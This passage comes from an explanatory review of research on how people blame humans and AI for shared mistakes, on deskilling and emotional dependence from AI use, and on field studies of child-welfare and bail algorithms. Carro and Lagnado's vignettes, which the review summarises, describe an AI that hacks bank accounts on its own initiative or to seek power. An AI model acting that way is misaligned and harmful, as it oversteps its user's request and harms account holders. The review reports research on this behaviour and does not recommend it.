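| 2, minor harm | Another employee | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | Themselves | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | Themselves | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | Another employee | 64 | 55 |

The human's score was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI partner. (Nyilasy and colleagues list the largest gap as 14 points in one place, but their other figures fit 13.) The researchers did not preregister their hypotheses and analyses, which left them more freedom to choose an analysis that gave a positive result. The first result was also fairly weak. But the gap appeared in all four experiments, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

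The experiments cannot show whether the gap comes from blaming the human more or blaming the AI less, because their sliders generally divided responsibility between the two. A participant who thought software could not be responsible for anything had to assign more responsibility to the human, even if she did not think he had behaved any worse. The first experiment, which produced the smallest gap, is a partial exception because its slider ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible".

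Nyilasy and colleagues think participants should have split the responsibility evenly, since nothing in the story singled out either member. This seems right for two human colleagues. But if software cannot be morally responsible, as Sparrow and Ryan argue, an even split makes little sense for a human and an AI system. Participants may also have assumed that the human was supposed to check the AI's work, which he might not have to do for an equal colleague.

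Participants also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In the second experiment, most answers were fairly close to an even split when both members were human, but answers to the serious case were about twice as spread out when one member was an AI system. Some participants gave the human nearly all of the responsibility, while others must have given the AI a large share.

Participants who imagined themselves in the team showed the same gap. Nyilasy and colleagues find this especially striking because people usually try to avoid blame. But participants risked nothing by accepting blame for an imaginary mistake, whereas a real loan officer could lose her job. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether people would accept a sanction or apologise.

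### Perceived autonomy and perceived mind

Nyilasy and colleagues think people shift responsibility to the human because they see the AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose what it does. Autonomy in this sense is different from having a mind. In their example, the Volkswagen emissions scandal, people blamed the company's mechanics less than the executives who had pressured them, though nobody doubted that the mechanics could think.

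In the second experiment, participants also compared the two members' autonomy on sliders. The human's autonomy score was 17.6 points higher when his partner was an AI system than when it was a human. Among participants who had read about the same kind of team, each extra point of autonomy went with about 0.30 extra points of responsibility. Multiplying these figures gives about 5.3 points, the part of the effect that perceived autonomy can account for statistically. The whole effect was 12.15 points:

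12.15 = 6.82 + 5.33

So perceived autonomy accounts for about 44 per cent of the effect but does not explain the other 6.82 points. In the third experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues tested whether working with an AI system made people feel less valuable, and so more eager to own up to mistakes, but found no sign of this.

This calculation, called a mediation analysis, has a well-known weakness. Nyilasy and colleagues varied the partner at random, but they measured how autonomous each member seemed rather than varying it, and they did so after asking about responsibility. Participants who had just held the human responsible may have rated him as more autonomous to be consistent.

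The fourth experiment tested whether people hold the AI less responsible because it seems to lack a mind. Participants rated the partner's ability to tell right from wrong, understand how others feel, remember things and make plans. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the AI about 3.6 and a human partner between 4.6 and 5.0. But people who saw more mind in the partner did not give the human a significantly different share of the responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that perceived autonomy, not perceived mind, explains the effect.

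This is the more likely of the two explanations, but the tests were not equally favourable to both. The researchers measured autonomy with the same kind of slider as responsibility, which may have made the two scores agree more. They measured mind in a different experiment, on a different scale, and combined memory and planning with moral understanding. People may think that software remembers things well and still excuse it because it cannot tell right from wrong, and the combined score might not show this. Joo (2024), by contrast, found that people blamed AI systems more, and the humans involved less, when they saw more mind in the AI.

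### When the AI chose the harmful means

A better test of autonomy is to vary how much the AI decides for itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) first told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to generate money. The user did not suggest anything illegal, but the system hacked into bank accounts. Participants rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. The average was 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

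In two further experiments, each with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado varied who made which decision:

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The human asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides to seek power and hacks to fund it | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the human to hack bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
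| The AI asks for money and the human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

People blamed the AI more than the user when the AI had chosen the crime, and blamed the user more when he had ordered it. This supports the autonomy explanation, because the researchers controlled how much freedom the AI had. But blame did not depend on whether the AI chose only the means or the goal as well. People seem to care mainly about who decided to commit the harmful act.

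The table also helps to resolve the apparent conflict with Nyilasy and colleagues. People blamed an AI less than a human in the same role. They gave a human who chose to hack a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. For following an order to hack, they gave a human 87 and an AI 47. Nyilasy and colleagues found much the same when they replaced a human partner with an AI partner. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, the AI got more blame than the user because it had committed a crime and the user had only asked for money.

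The studies also differed in what participants knew. Carro and Lagnado told them who had decided what, while Nyilasy and colleagues did not specify. People who do not know who made a mistake have to rely on assumptions about who usually makes decisions at a bank, and they probably assume the human does.

An older study of cars had similar results. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore be too lenient about faults in automated cars.

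The pattern is not universal. Carro and Lagnado cite two later studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the system more than the human, and a study of everyday collaboration in which people held AI systems more responsible. The explanation remains somewhat speculative, because no experiment described here changed only what participants knew about who made the mistake while having them rate the human and the AI on separate scales. But it accounts for the main results without assuming that people generally prefer to blame humans or machines.

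### Whom the story leaves out

Blame also depends on who else is involved. In their fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer had failed to run security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and judged the user less harshly than participants in the earlier experiment had, while their judgements of the AI hardly changed. They still seemed to hold the developer responsible even though the AI had acted on its own, which is the kind of case that philosophers who worry about responsibility gaps often describe.

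The fifth experiment changed only the description of the AI. Participants read about a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out, instead of a single system. When the AI had chosen the illegal means, they rated the user's blame at 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. These figures come from different groups recruited at different times, but the difference is large, and nothing about the user's conduct can justify it, since the user made the same request in both stories.

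A company could use this after an accident. Its lawyers could truthfully describe one product as several interacting components, which might move some of the blame away from whoever gave it the task. They could also describe a team of two, the employee and "the AI", and leave out the managers who set the workload. Nyilasy and colleagues gave their participants only the employee and the AI to choose from. If people could divide responsibility only between the software and the bank officer who had two minutes for each application, they might give her some of her manager's share.

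People disagree about whether blaming a machine makes sense. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 people about harmful decisions by AI systems. Participants who thought machines could be suitable targets of blame blamed them about as much as they blamed the people involved, while the others did not blame them. An average blame score for the AI may therefore match the views of very few people.

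Other considerations affected judgements of people much more than judgements of machines. When a decision seemed unfair, blame rose mainly for the developers, and when it seemed harmful, blame rose mainly for the users. A simple explanation of the AI's decision did not change how much participants blamed anyone. When the explanation showed that the AI had discriminated, for example by race or gender, participants blamed its developers and users more but did not blame the AI more. Lima and colleagues also tried to change how autonomous the AI seemed, but failed, so their studies do not directly test the autonomy explanation.

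Whether software can deserve blame is a philosophical question that a majority of participants cannot settle. Their judgements of humans may be unreliable too. In *Who is responsible?*, a conceptual paper with no experiment, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue that blame often follows power and stereotype, and that people from disadvantaged groups may be blamed more after a robot makes a mistake. They offer this partly as a reason for more research. If they are right, many people blaming a junior employee is weak evidence that she did anything wrong. Whether she did depends on what she knew and what she could have changed.

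The short written stories used in these studies, called vignettes, state in a few sentences what a real inquiry might take months to discover, or leave it out. The participants came from online panels, mostly in English-speaking countries, and had no colleagues to protect and no reputation at stake. The stories are useful for comparing reactions to two versions of the same event, but nobody should expect a specific blame score, such as 78, to recur in a different story, let alone in a workplace.

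### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 people to judge, as jurors would, radiologists whose patients had sued them for missing something on a scan. When the radiologist had missed a brain bleed without using AI, 56.3 per cent of participants sided against him. The share was 72.9 per cent when an AI system had found the bleed and he had still missed it. Fewer participants sided against him when they also learned how often the AI was wrong.

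It can be reasonable to blame the second radiologist more, because the AI's warning gave him a reason to look again that the first radiologist lacked. How much more depends on how often the warnings are right. Suppose the software flags 100 scans that a radiologist thinks are clear. If 50 of those patients have a bleed, dismissing all the warnings would be reckless. If only two do, the radiologist is right about the other 98, and missing one of the two bleeds may be an understandable mistake.

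Jurors see only the case that ended in court, in which the AI was right. Stedtler and Leventi describe research on hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Knowing about the 98 false alarms would make it much easier for jurors to see why a careful radiologist might dismiss the next alarm, so courts have a good reason to let them hear the error rate. It is less clear how well jurors would use it, since they could treat any error rate as a general excuse for ignoring the AI.

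The result gives radiologists an incentive to defer to the software. A radiologist who is fairly sure that an alarm is false can follow it anyway and order another test. If he overrides it and is wrong, the patient suffers, and a juror is more likely to side against him than if he had worked without the software.

A rough calculation shows how this could change his decisions. Suppose he considers only his legal risk and used to order a second test whenever the chance of a bleed was above one in 50. The share of people who would side against him after a missed bleed has risen by about 30 per cent, from 56.3 per cent to 72.9 per cent. If his legal risk rises in proportion, he should now order the test whenever the chance is above about one in 65. These extra tests would be in addition to any he orders because the alarm gives him a medical reason to think a bleed more likely.

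The effect is probably less exact than the calculation suggests. Bernstein and colleagues measured the opinions of individuals, while real jurors discuss a case together after hearing witnesses and legal instructions. Many disputes never reach a jury, and an insurer or a hospital may absorb much of the cost. Radiologists also care about their patients. Still, they can worry about the risk without knowing exactly how large it is, and a radiologist who has read about such a case may decide that overriding an alarm is not worth the trouble.

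The incentive mainly favours accepting alarms. If the software reports no bleed but the radiologist suspects one, he can order a test with little fear of being sued for missing something. If the software reports a bleed and he sees none, relying on his own judgement is a legal risk. Radiologists may therefore catch fewer of the software's false alarms, even though the hospital pays them partly to catch these errors. Accepting more alarms could still benefit patients, but fear of a lawsuit is a poor basis for deciding when a further test is worth its cost.

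Participants were more lenient when the radiologist had not used any software, so a radiologist could also respond by avoiding it. That would be perverse if the software finds bleeds he would otherwise miss.

The order in which he works may matter too. In a single read, he looks at the scan once, together with the software's findings. In a double read, he examines it unaided first, then looks again with the findings. The double read gives him a record of his own judgement, which a juror might see as evidence that he took care, though a juror might also think that he had two chances to find the bleed and missed it both times.

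### Managers who cannot agree

Employers assign blame far more often than juries do, and they disagree about how to do it. Researchers at the Wharton business school and the consulting firm GBK Collective surveyed more than 1,000 managers, executives, owners and founders for *The Adaptive Advantage*, published in October 2026. One question was who should answer for a serious mistake by an AI agent. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that about a quarter named the employee who used the agent, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. About 10 per cent named the vendor, and about 10 per cent were unsure.

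The tax software company Avalara asked a similar question with different answer choices. According to Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI*, 20 per cent named the individual who manages or deploys the agent, 19 per cent the team that does so, and 16 per cent the executive who approved the investment. Another 23 per cent said that it was unclear or that nobody was responsible. The remaining 22 per cent named the vendor, about twice its share in the Wharton survey, perhaps because Avalara's answer choice specified that the contract made the vendor responsible. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different respondents, but it shows how much such figures can depend on the choices offered.

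Respondents may disagree partly because they were asked to name only one party. Entrepreneur describes an employee at a large American retailer who used an AI agent to automate emails to customers. The instructions contained a mistake, and the agent sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. The story comes from an executive at a company that sells employee-monitoring software, who has an interest in such stories, but it is plausible. The employee presumably wrote the faulty instructions. If a manager also let the agent send emails without approval, and the risk team let it reach thousands of customers without a test, all three of the survey's popular answers are partly right. Too many people would then be responsible rather than too few, as Kiener would expect.

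Managers may also have understood the question in different ways. One might name the employee because she made the mistake, another the manager because he has to explain it to customers, and a third the risk team because its job is to prevent such mistakes. These answers concern blame, answerability and a duty of care respectively, so they do not contradict each other. The survey therefore shows that companies lack a common practice, but not necessarily that managers disagree about who did wrong.

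The name a company gives its software may affect how responsible its managers feel. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes an experiment in which managers and executives had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. Some were told the documents came from an AI tool, and others that they came from an AI team member called Alex-3. Across all 813 usable responses, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

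The result was different for managers whose organisations already had AI "employees". Those who reviewed Alex-3's documents monitored them 16 per cent less intensively than those who reviewed the tool's, relied more on additional reviews by other people, and shifted accountability from themselves to the AI. This fits the autonomy explanation, since a named colleague seems freer to make decisions than a tool does. The study also measured behaviour, which most studies of blame do not. But researchers who look at several subgroups can find a difference in one of them by chance, and organisations with AI "employees" may differ from others in many ways. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

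If this finding holds up, it is a reason not to call software an employee. The managers in this subgroup seem to have felt less accountable for documents they were still supposed to check. An outsider who blamed them for missing an error would probably not accept that Alex-3 was responsible, and neither would most of the philosophers discussed earlier.

Many companies rely on such checks. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese article on the Wharton survey, reports that 48 per cent of the managers surveyed said AI could carry out work only after a person approved it. Another 35 per cent used it for suggestions or drafts and left the final decision to people, and 17 per cent let it act on its own, with monitoring or spot checks. Jeremy Korst, who co-wrote the survey, said that when he asked senior leaders who was responsible for an agent's mistakes, the most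 common answer was that they had never thought about it. Their employees may therefore approve an agent's work for months without knowing whether they will have to answer for it.

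## Follow-up studies of dependence and loss of skill

Someone who approves an agent's work for months may come to depend on the agent. Most participants in the experiments described so far used a machine for about an hour, and few had to manage without it afterwards.

A person depends on a machine when she relies on it and would be worse off if she stopped. The emergency doctor may use her scan software on every shift without depending on it, provided she still reads scans as well as ever when it breaks down. If she reads them worse than she used to, she may have lost skill. Or she may still have the skill but no longer look carefully, which is a loss of vigilance. If she talks to a chatbot at home, stopping might leave her lonely or distressed, which is a sign of emotional need. Someone can have any of these problems without the others, so researchers have to test for them separately.

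### Doctors who work without the software again

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel. She looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can analyze the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors find adenomas in a larger share of examinations have a lower risk of bowel cancer later.

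In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for colonoscopy. They counted only the examinations in which the doctors worked without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

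This is a large drop for three months, but nobody assigned the software at random. The season changed, and the patients may have changed too. If doctors tended to use the software on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the remaining patients even if their skill had not declined. The association remained after a statistical adjustment for other factors, but an adjustment cannot account for differences that nobody recorded.

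*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reported a Norwegian trial that did not find a loss of skill. Thirteen endoscopists worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 examinations in all. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a less well-tested measure of skill than adenoma detection.

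| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided detection had changed significantly. Six of the 13 doctors did worse after the software than before it, five did better, and two stayed about the same.

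Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. They suggest that deskilling may therefore be temporary. This is plausible, but the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case they would have lost little skill from using it.

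The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss of skill. The plausible range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. For the inexperienced doctors, an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and they would normally have improved in that time, which could hide some harm from the software. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a year, then have them all work unaided.

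### Learners who never acquire the skill

Deskilling can only affect people who already have a skill, such as experienced endoscopists. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes a review in the New England Journal of Medicine that distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which trainees fail to develop a competence, and "mis-skilling", in which they adopt the AI's errors. Never-skilling is easier to study experimentally than deskilling, because people can learn something new in an afternoon, while an expert may take years to lose a skill.

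*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such experiment described here. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it was a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with no chatbot. Everyone then took a test without AI.

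KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than pupils without one, but scored 17 per cent lower on the test. Pupils with a version that gave hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems correctly and did about as well on the test as pupils without a chatbot. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

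Because the trial was randomised, it is good evidence that access to the ordinary chatbot caused the lower scores. It also shows that assisted work can be a misleading measure of learning. A teacher who saw only the practice problems would have thought both chatbots a great success, although the ordinary one lowered test scores and the other made no difference to them. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning. The trial does not show whether they caught up later in the year.

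In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a programming library that was new to all of them. Half could use a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a quiz on the library without AI.

Programmers who had used the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 per cent of the marks, though Shen and Tamkin give the figure as 17 per cent. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average programmer with the chatbot did worse than about 77 per cent of those without it. The widest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, which is also the skill people need to check code written by an AI system. Shen and Tamkin think this gap arose because programmers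 without the chatbot ran into more errors and had to fix them.

The chatbot users were not significantly faster on average. But four of the 26 people without the chatbot ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished. Because the 35-minute limit cut those four people off, the comparison probably understates how much time the chatbot saved.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the chatbot users by how they had used it:

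| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

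The researchers assigned programmers the chatbot but not a way of using it, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. The groups were also very small. The study is therefore weak evidence that people can avoid the harm by asking for explanations. The hint version in the Turkish school is better evidence that the form of help matters, because researchers there assigned it at random.

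Participants also received a fixed fee, were told to finish as quickly as possible, and had no reason to expect to need the library again. Someone starting a job that depends on it might try harder to learn it. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment shows what people failed to learn in an hour, but not whether a year of such work would widen the gap or close it.

Records of people's practice over longer periods could help, but they are hard to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) examined competitive programmers' practice on the website Codeforces for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Newer users who had reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where AI is forbidden, tended to perform better without AI if their practice had shifted more towards this pattern.

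This does not contradict the experiments. Yao thinks that some programmers use AI to support their practice and others use it to replace practice, and that the qualifying rounds exclude the second group. If so, an analysis of only the people who qualified would miss most of the people AI had harmed. The signs of AI use are also ambiguous, since programmers who have simply improved also solve more problems at the first attempt.

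*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot study in which students did much better on assignments for which they could use AI than in supervised examinations without it. But assignments and examinations also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap does not measure AI's effect on their learning.

### People who stop looking

The Polish endoscopists may have searched less actively, since it seems unlikely that they forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. If the doctors carried this habit over to unaided examinations, they would have missed more adenomas without losing the ability to recognise one, so researchers cannot distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of vigilance using detection rates alone. The habit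 might also disappear quickly once the software was gone, which would fit the Norwegian result.

Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared people who received a chatbot's instructions for solving a problem, its answer alone, or both. Direct answers made people worse at catching the chatbot's later errors. Similarly, Vicente and Matute's students followed the AI's mistakes increasingly often if they had not read how accurate it was.

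It may be sensible to check somewhat less after a run of correct answers, but it is a mistake to stop checking when a missed error could still do serious harm. Both experiments were also much shorter than the time people spend in a job, so they suggest how vigilance might fade but don't show how far it would fall over a year.

The problem may get worse as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that as a system makes fewer errors, an organisation has to pay more to keep people vigilant. Suppose a reviewer checks one answer a minute and never misses a mistake. She finds a mistake about every ten minutes if the system is wrong one time in ten, but only about every two working days if it is wrong one time in 1,000. The article recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

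Explaining each answer may not keep her alert either. In Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, Spatola cites research suggesting that explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a good reason to look for faults. A reviewer with a long queue and a quota may meet neither condition. Her employer could measure her vigilance by occasionally inserting a case with a known error and recording whether she catches it, and could repeat this over months, since testing her only when the system is new would miss a later decline.

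### Emotional need

Even a chatbot that makes no factual mistakes could leave a user lonely without it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

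MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* associates personal conversations with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, less emotional dependence. However, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions in their revised abstract. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to.

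The finding about heavy use received a lot of attention, but it comes from the part of the trial that was not randomised. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may spend more time with chatbots. According to the MIT Media Lab page, the design cannot establish which causes the other. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether four weeks of use made people lonelier on average. With about 330 people for each type of conversation, it could also have missed small differences between the types.

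Time spent is a poor measure of emotional need, since people also spend more time on things they enjoy. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, described longitudinal studies in which people sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. This is closer to what we normally mean by dependence. Users became most attached to systems that made moderate attempts to form a relationship with them. If this result holds up, reducing such attempts may not make users less attached.

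### Acting on personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95 per cent answered further questions two to three weeks later.

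Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who had discussed hobbies. Giving the chatbot information about the participant raised the share from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. People followed advice somewhat less often on the most severe problems, but 62 per cent still did.

These are self-reports, and participants may have exaggerated to seem cooperative. We also cannot learn much about people's attitude to machines from the comparison with hobbies, because someone with a health problem has more reason to act than someone chatting about gardening. The study had no human adviser, so we do not know whether a friend or counsellor would have had more influence.

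Luettgau and colleagues worry that people followed advice with serious consequences about as often as other advice. But following such advice is a mistake only if the advice is bad or the person has no good reason to accept it. A filter replaced replies it flagged as potentially harmful, and when the researchers reviewed the flagged replies, they judged only 0.09 per cent of all the chatbot's messages potentially harmful. The trial shows that a chatbot can influence what people do, but it does not show that people cannot recognise bad advice.

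The advice did not make people noticeably happier. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who did not, but this was equally true in the hobbies group. Perhaps people who were already prepared to make changes both followed the advice and felt better.

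One 20-minute conversation is too short to make someone dependent on a chatbot, so the trial is better evidence of influence than of dependence. People with more experience of chatbots were more likely to follow the advice. Experience may make people rely on chatbots more, or people who find the advice useful may keep using them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. It uses "disempowerment" to describe conversations that could leave people less able to see their situation accurately or to judge and act for themselves. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for "reality distortion", the risk that the user would come away with seriously false beliefs. In about one in 300, there were signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Software development made up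 about 40 per cent of use but carried minimal risk.

The rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion. Disempowerment seemed to have actually happened in fewer conversations. When events are this rare, even small classification errors matter. If an automated classifier wrongly flagged one in 2,000 ordinary conversations, about two-thirds of those it flagged for reality distortion would be false alarms.

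Because the analysis had no comparison group and covered a single week, it can show how often worrying conversations occur, but not whether the chatbot caused a person's difficulties or what she did afterwards. Someone who asks a chatbot to make every decision may be losing confidence in her own judgement as a result, or may have turned to it because she had already lost that confidence.

### When dependence is wrong

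Dependence is often harmless. Many adults would struggle to do long division without a calculator, but calculators are cheap, almost never wrong and easy to replace. We also depend on surgeons and electricians, who keep their skills in practice and have colleagues who can take over. A blind person may depend heavily on software that reads labels aloud and be more independent because of it. In these cases, people have no reason to stop just because stopping would be hard.

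Loss of skill matters more when the person has to take over from the machine. Shen and Tamkin compare AI with accounting software, which freed accountants from routine calculations to work on better tax strategies. The accountants remained liable for errors, so they still needed to know enough to find them. A programmer who will use a library once and have an expert check the result can reasonably let a chatbot write the code, but one who will review code for that library for the next five years needs the knowledge that the chatbot users in the experiment failed to gain.

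The emergency doctor's loss of skill likewise endangers patients if the hospital expects her to read scans whenever the software fails. The loss matters much less if the hospital sends those scans to a well-practised radiologist instead. Even then, someone has to stay skilled enough to judge whether the next version of the software is good. A profession can lose this ability through many individually reasonable decisions to rely on the software.

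AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* reports that more than 80 per cent of American physicians now use AI in their work. Doctors have promised their patients competence. According to epocrates, a September 2026 position paper by the American College of Physicians in the Annals of Internal Medicine names competence as one of the ethical principles that should guide doctors' use of AI.

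But working without AI to keep a skill can harm other people. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found polyps in 39.5 per cent of examinations with the software and 31.9 per cent before they had it. On these figures, a clinic that made them work unaided half the time would find polyps in about four fewer patients per 100. That is a large drop in detection to accept for the sake of practice, particularly as it is uncertain how much skill doctors lose. Where recorded examinations are a good enough substitute, doctors should practise on those instead.

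Dependence is also worrying when a person loses the ability to judge for herself. If she cannot do long division, a calculator gives her the answer she would have reached with more practice. But whether she should leave her partner depends partly on what she wants and can live with, and working this out is part of making the decision. Someone who always hands such questions to a chatbot may also become less able to notice bad advice. Asking for advice is not itself the problem, since people have long depended on parents, priests and friends for the same decisions. But a company that earns money when she returns has a reason to keep her asking, whereas a good friend might tell her to make up her own mind.

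People who become dependent on AI may not be at fault. The Turkish pupils overestimated how much they had learned, so they could not easily judge whether the chatbot was worth using. A junior programmer whose manager rewards only speed has little choice but to delegate to AI. A company that knows its users are seeking out its chatbot more but enjoying it less has a duty to change the product, because it can see a pattern that each user may take for a personal weakness.

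## Field studies of machine advice at work

In most of the experiments described so far, people used an unfamiliar system and had little to lose. People at work usually know the system from daily use, and may harm someone if they follow wrong advice. Field studies examine records of such work, but researchers seldom control who gets the advice and often cannot find out what the right decision would have been.

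### Child-welfare calls with faulty scores

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool used public records about the family to estimate the risk that a child would later be removed from home, or that someone would report the family again, and showed a score from 1 to 20. If the risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled an investigation mandatory, and a worker who wanted to drop the case needed a supervisor's approval.

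For a time, a fault replaced some of the records with zeros, so staff sometimes saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and studied decisions on 11,802 calls from before and after the tool arrived. Most of the scores staff saw were right or nearly right.

The tool changed which families the staff investigated, but not how many. Before they had the tool, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls that a correct score would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. They did not always follow it, investigating 66 per cent of all the calls it labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

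That gap is modest, and staff still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families. They did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations in the first group, compared with 15 per cent in the second.

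The staff may never have noticed that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the original records, which the fault had not affected. A worker who judged the case from these would often have come close to the correct score without suspecting the one on her screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers who join later may not develop the same skill, as Bainbridge feared for the successors of manual operators.

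The study is good evidence that independent information protects people against a broken tool, but it does not show that staff made better decisions than a working tool would have. Once they had the tool, staff declined to investigate 29 per cent of the calls that qualified for the mandatory label. Some of those decisions may have been wise and others serious mistakes, but nobody visited the families to find out.

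### Judges who override an algorithm

A judge who sets bail decides whether a defendant can go home before trial, often with an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines these decisions in one American city. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

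These figures are hard to establish because when a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come to court. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to estimate what would have happened, so their result depends on the assumptions behind those methods.

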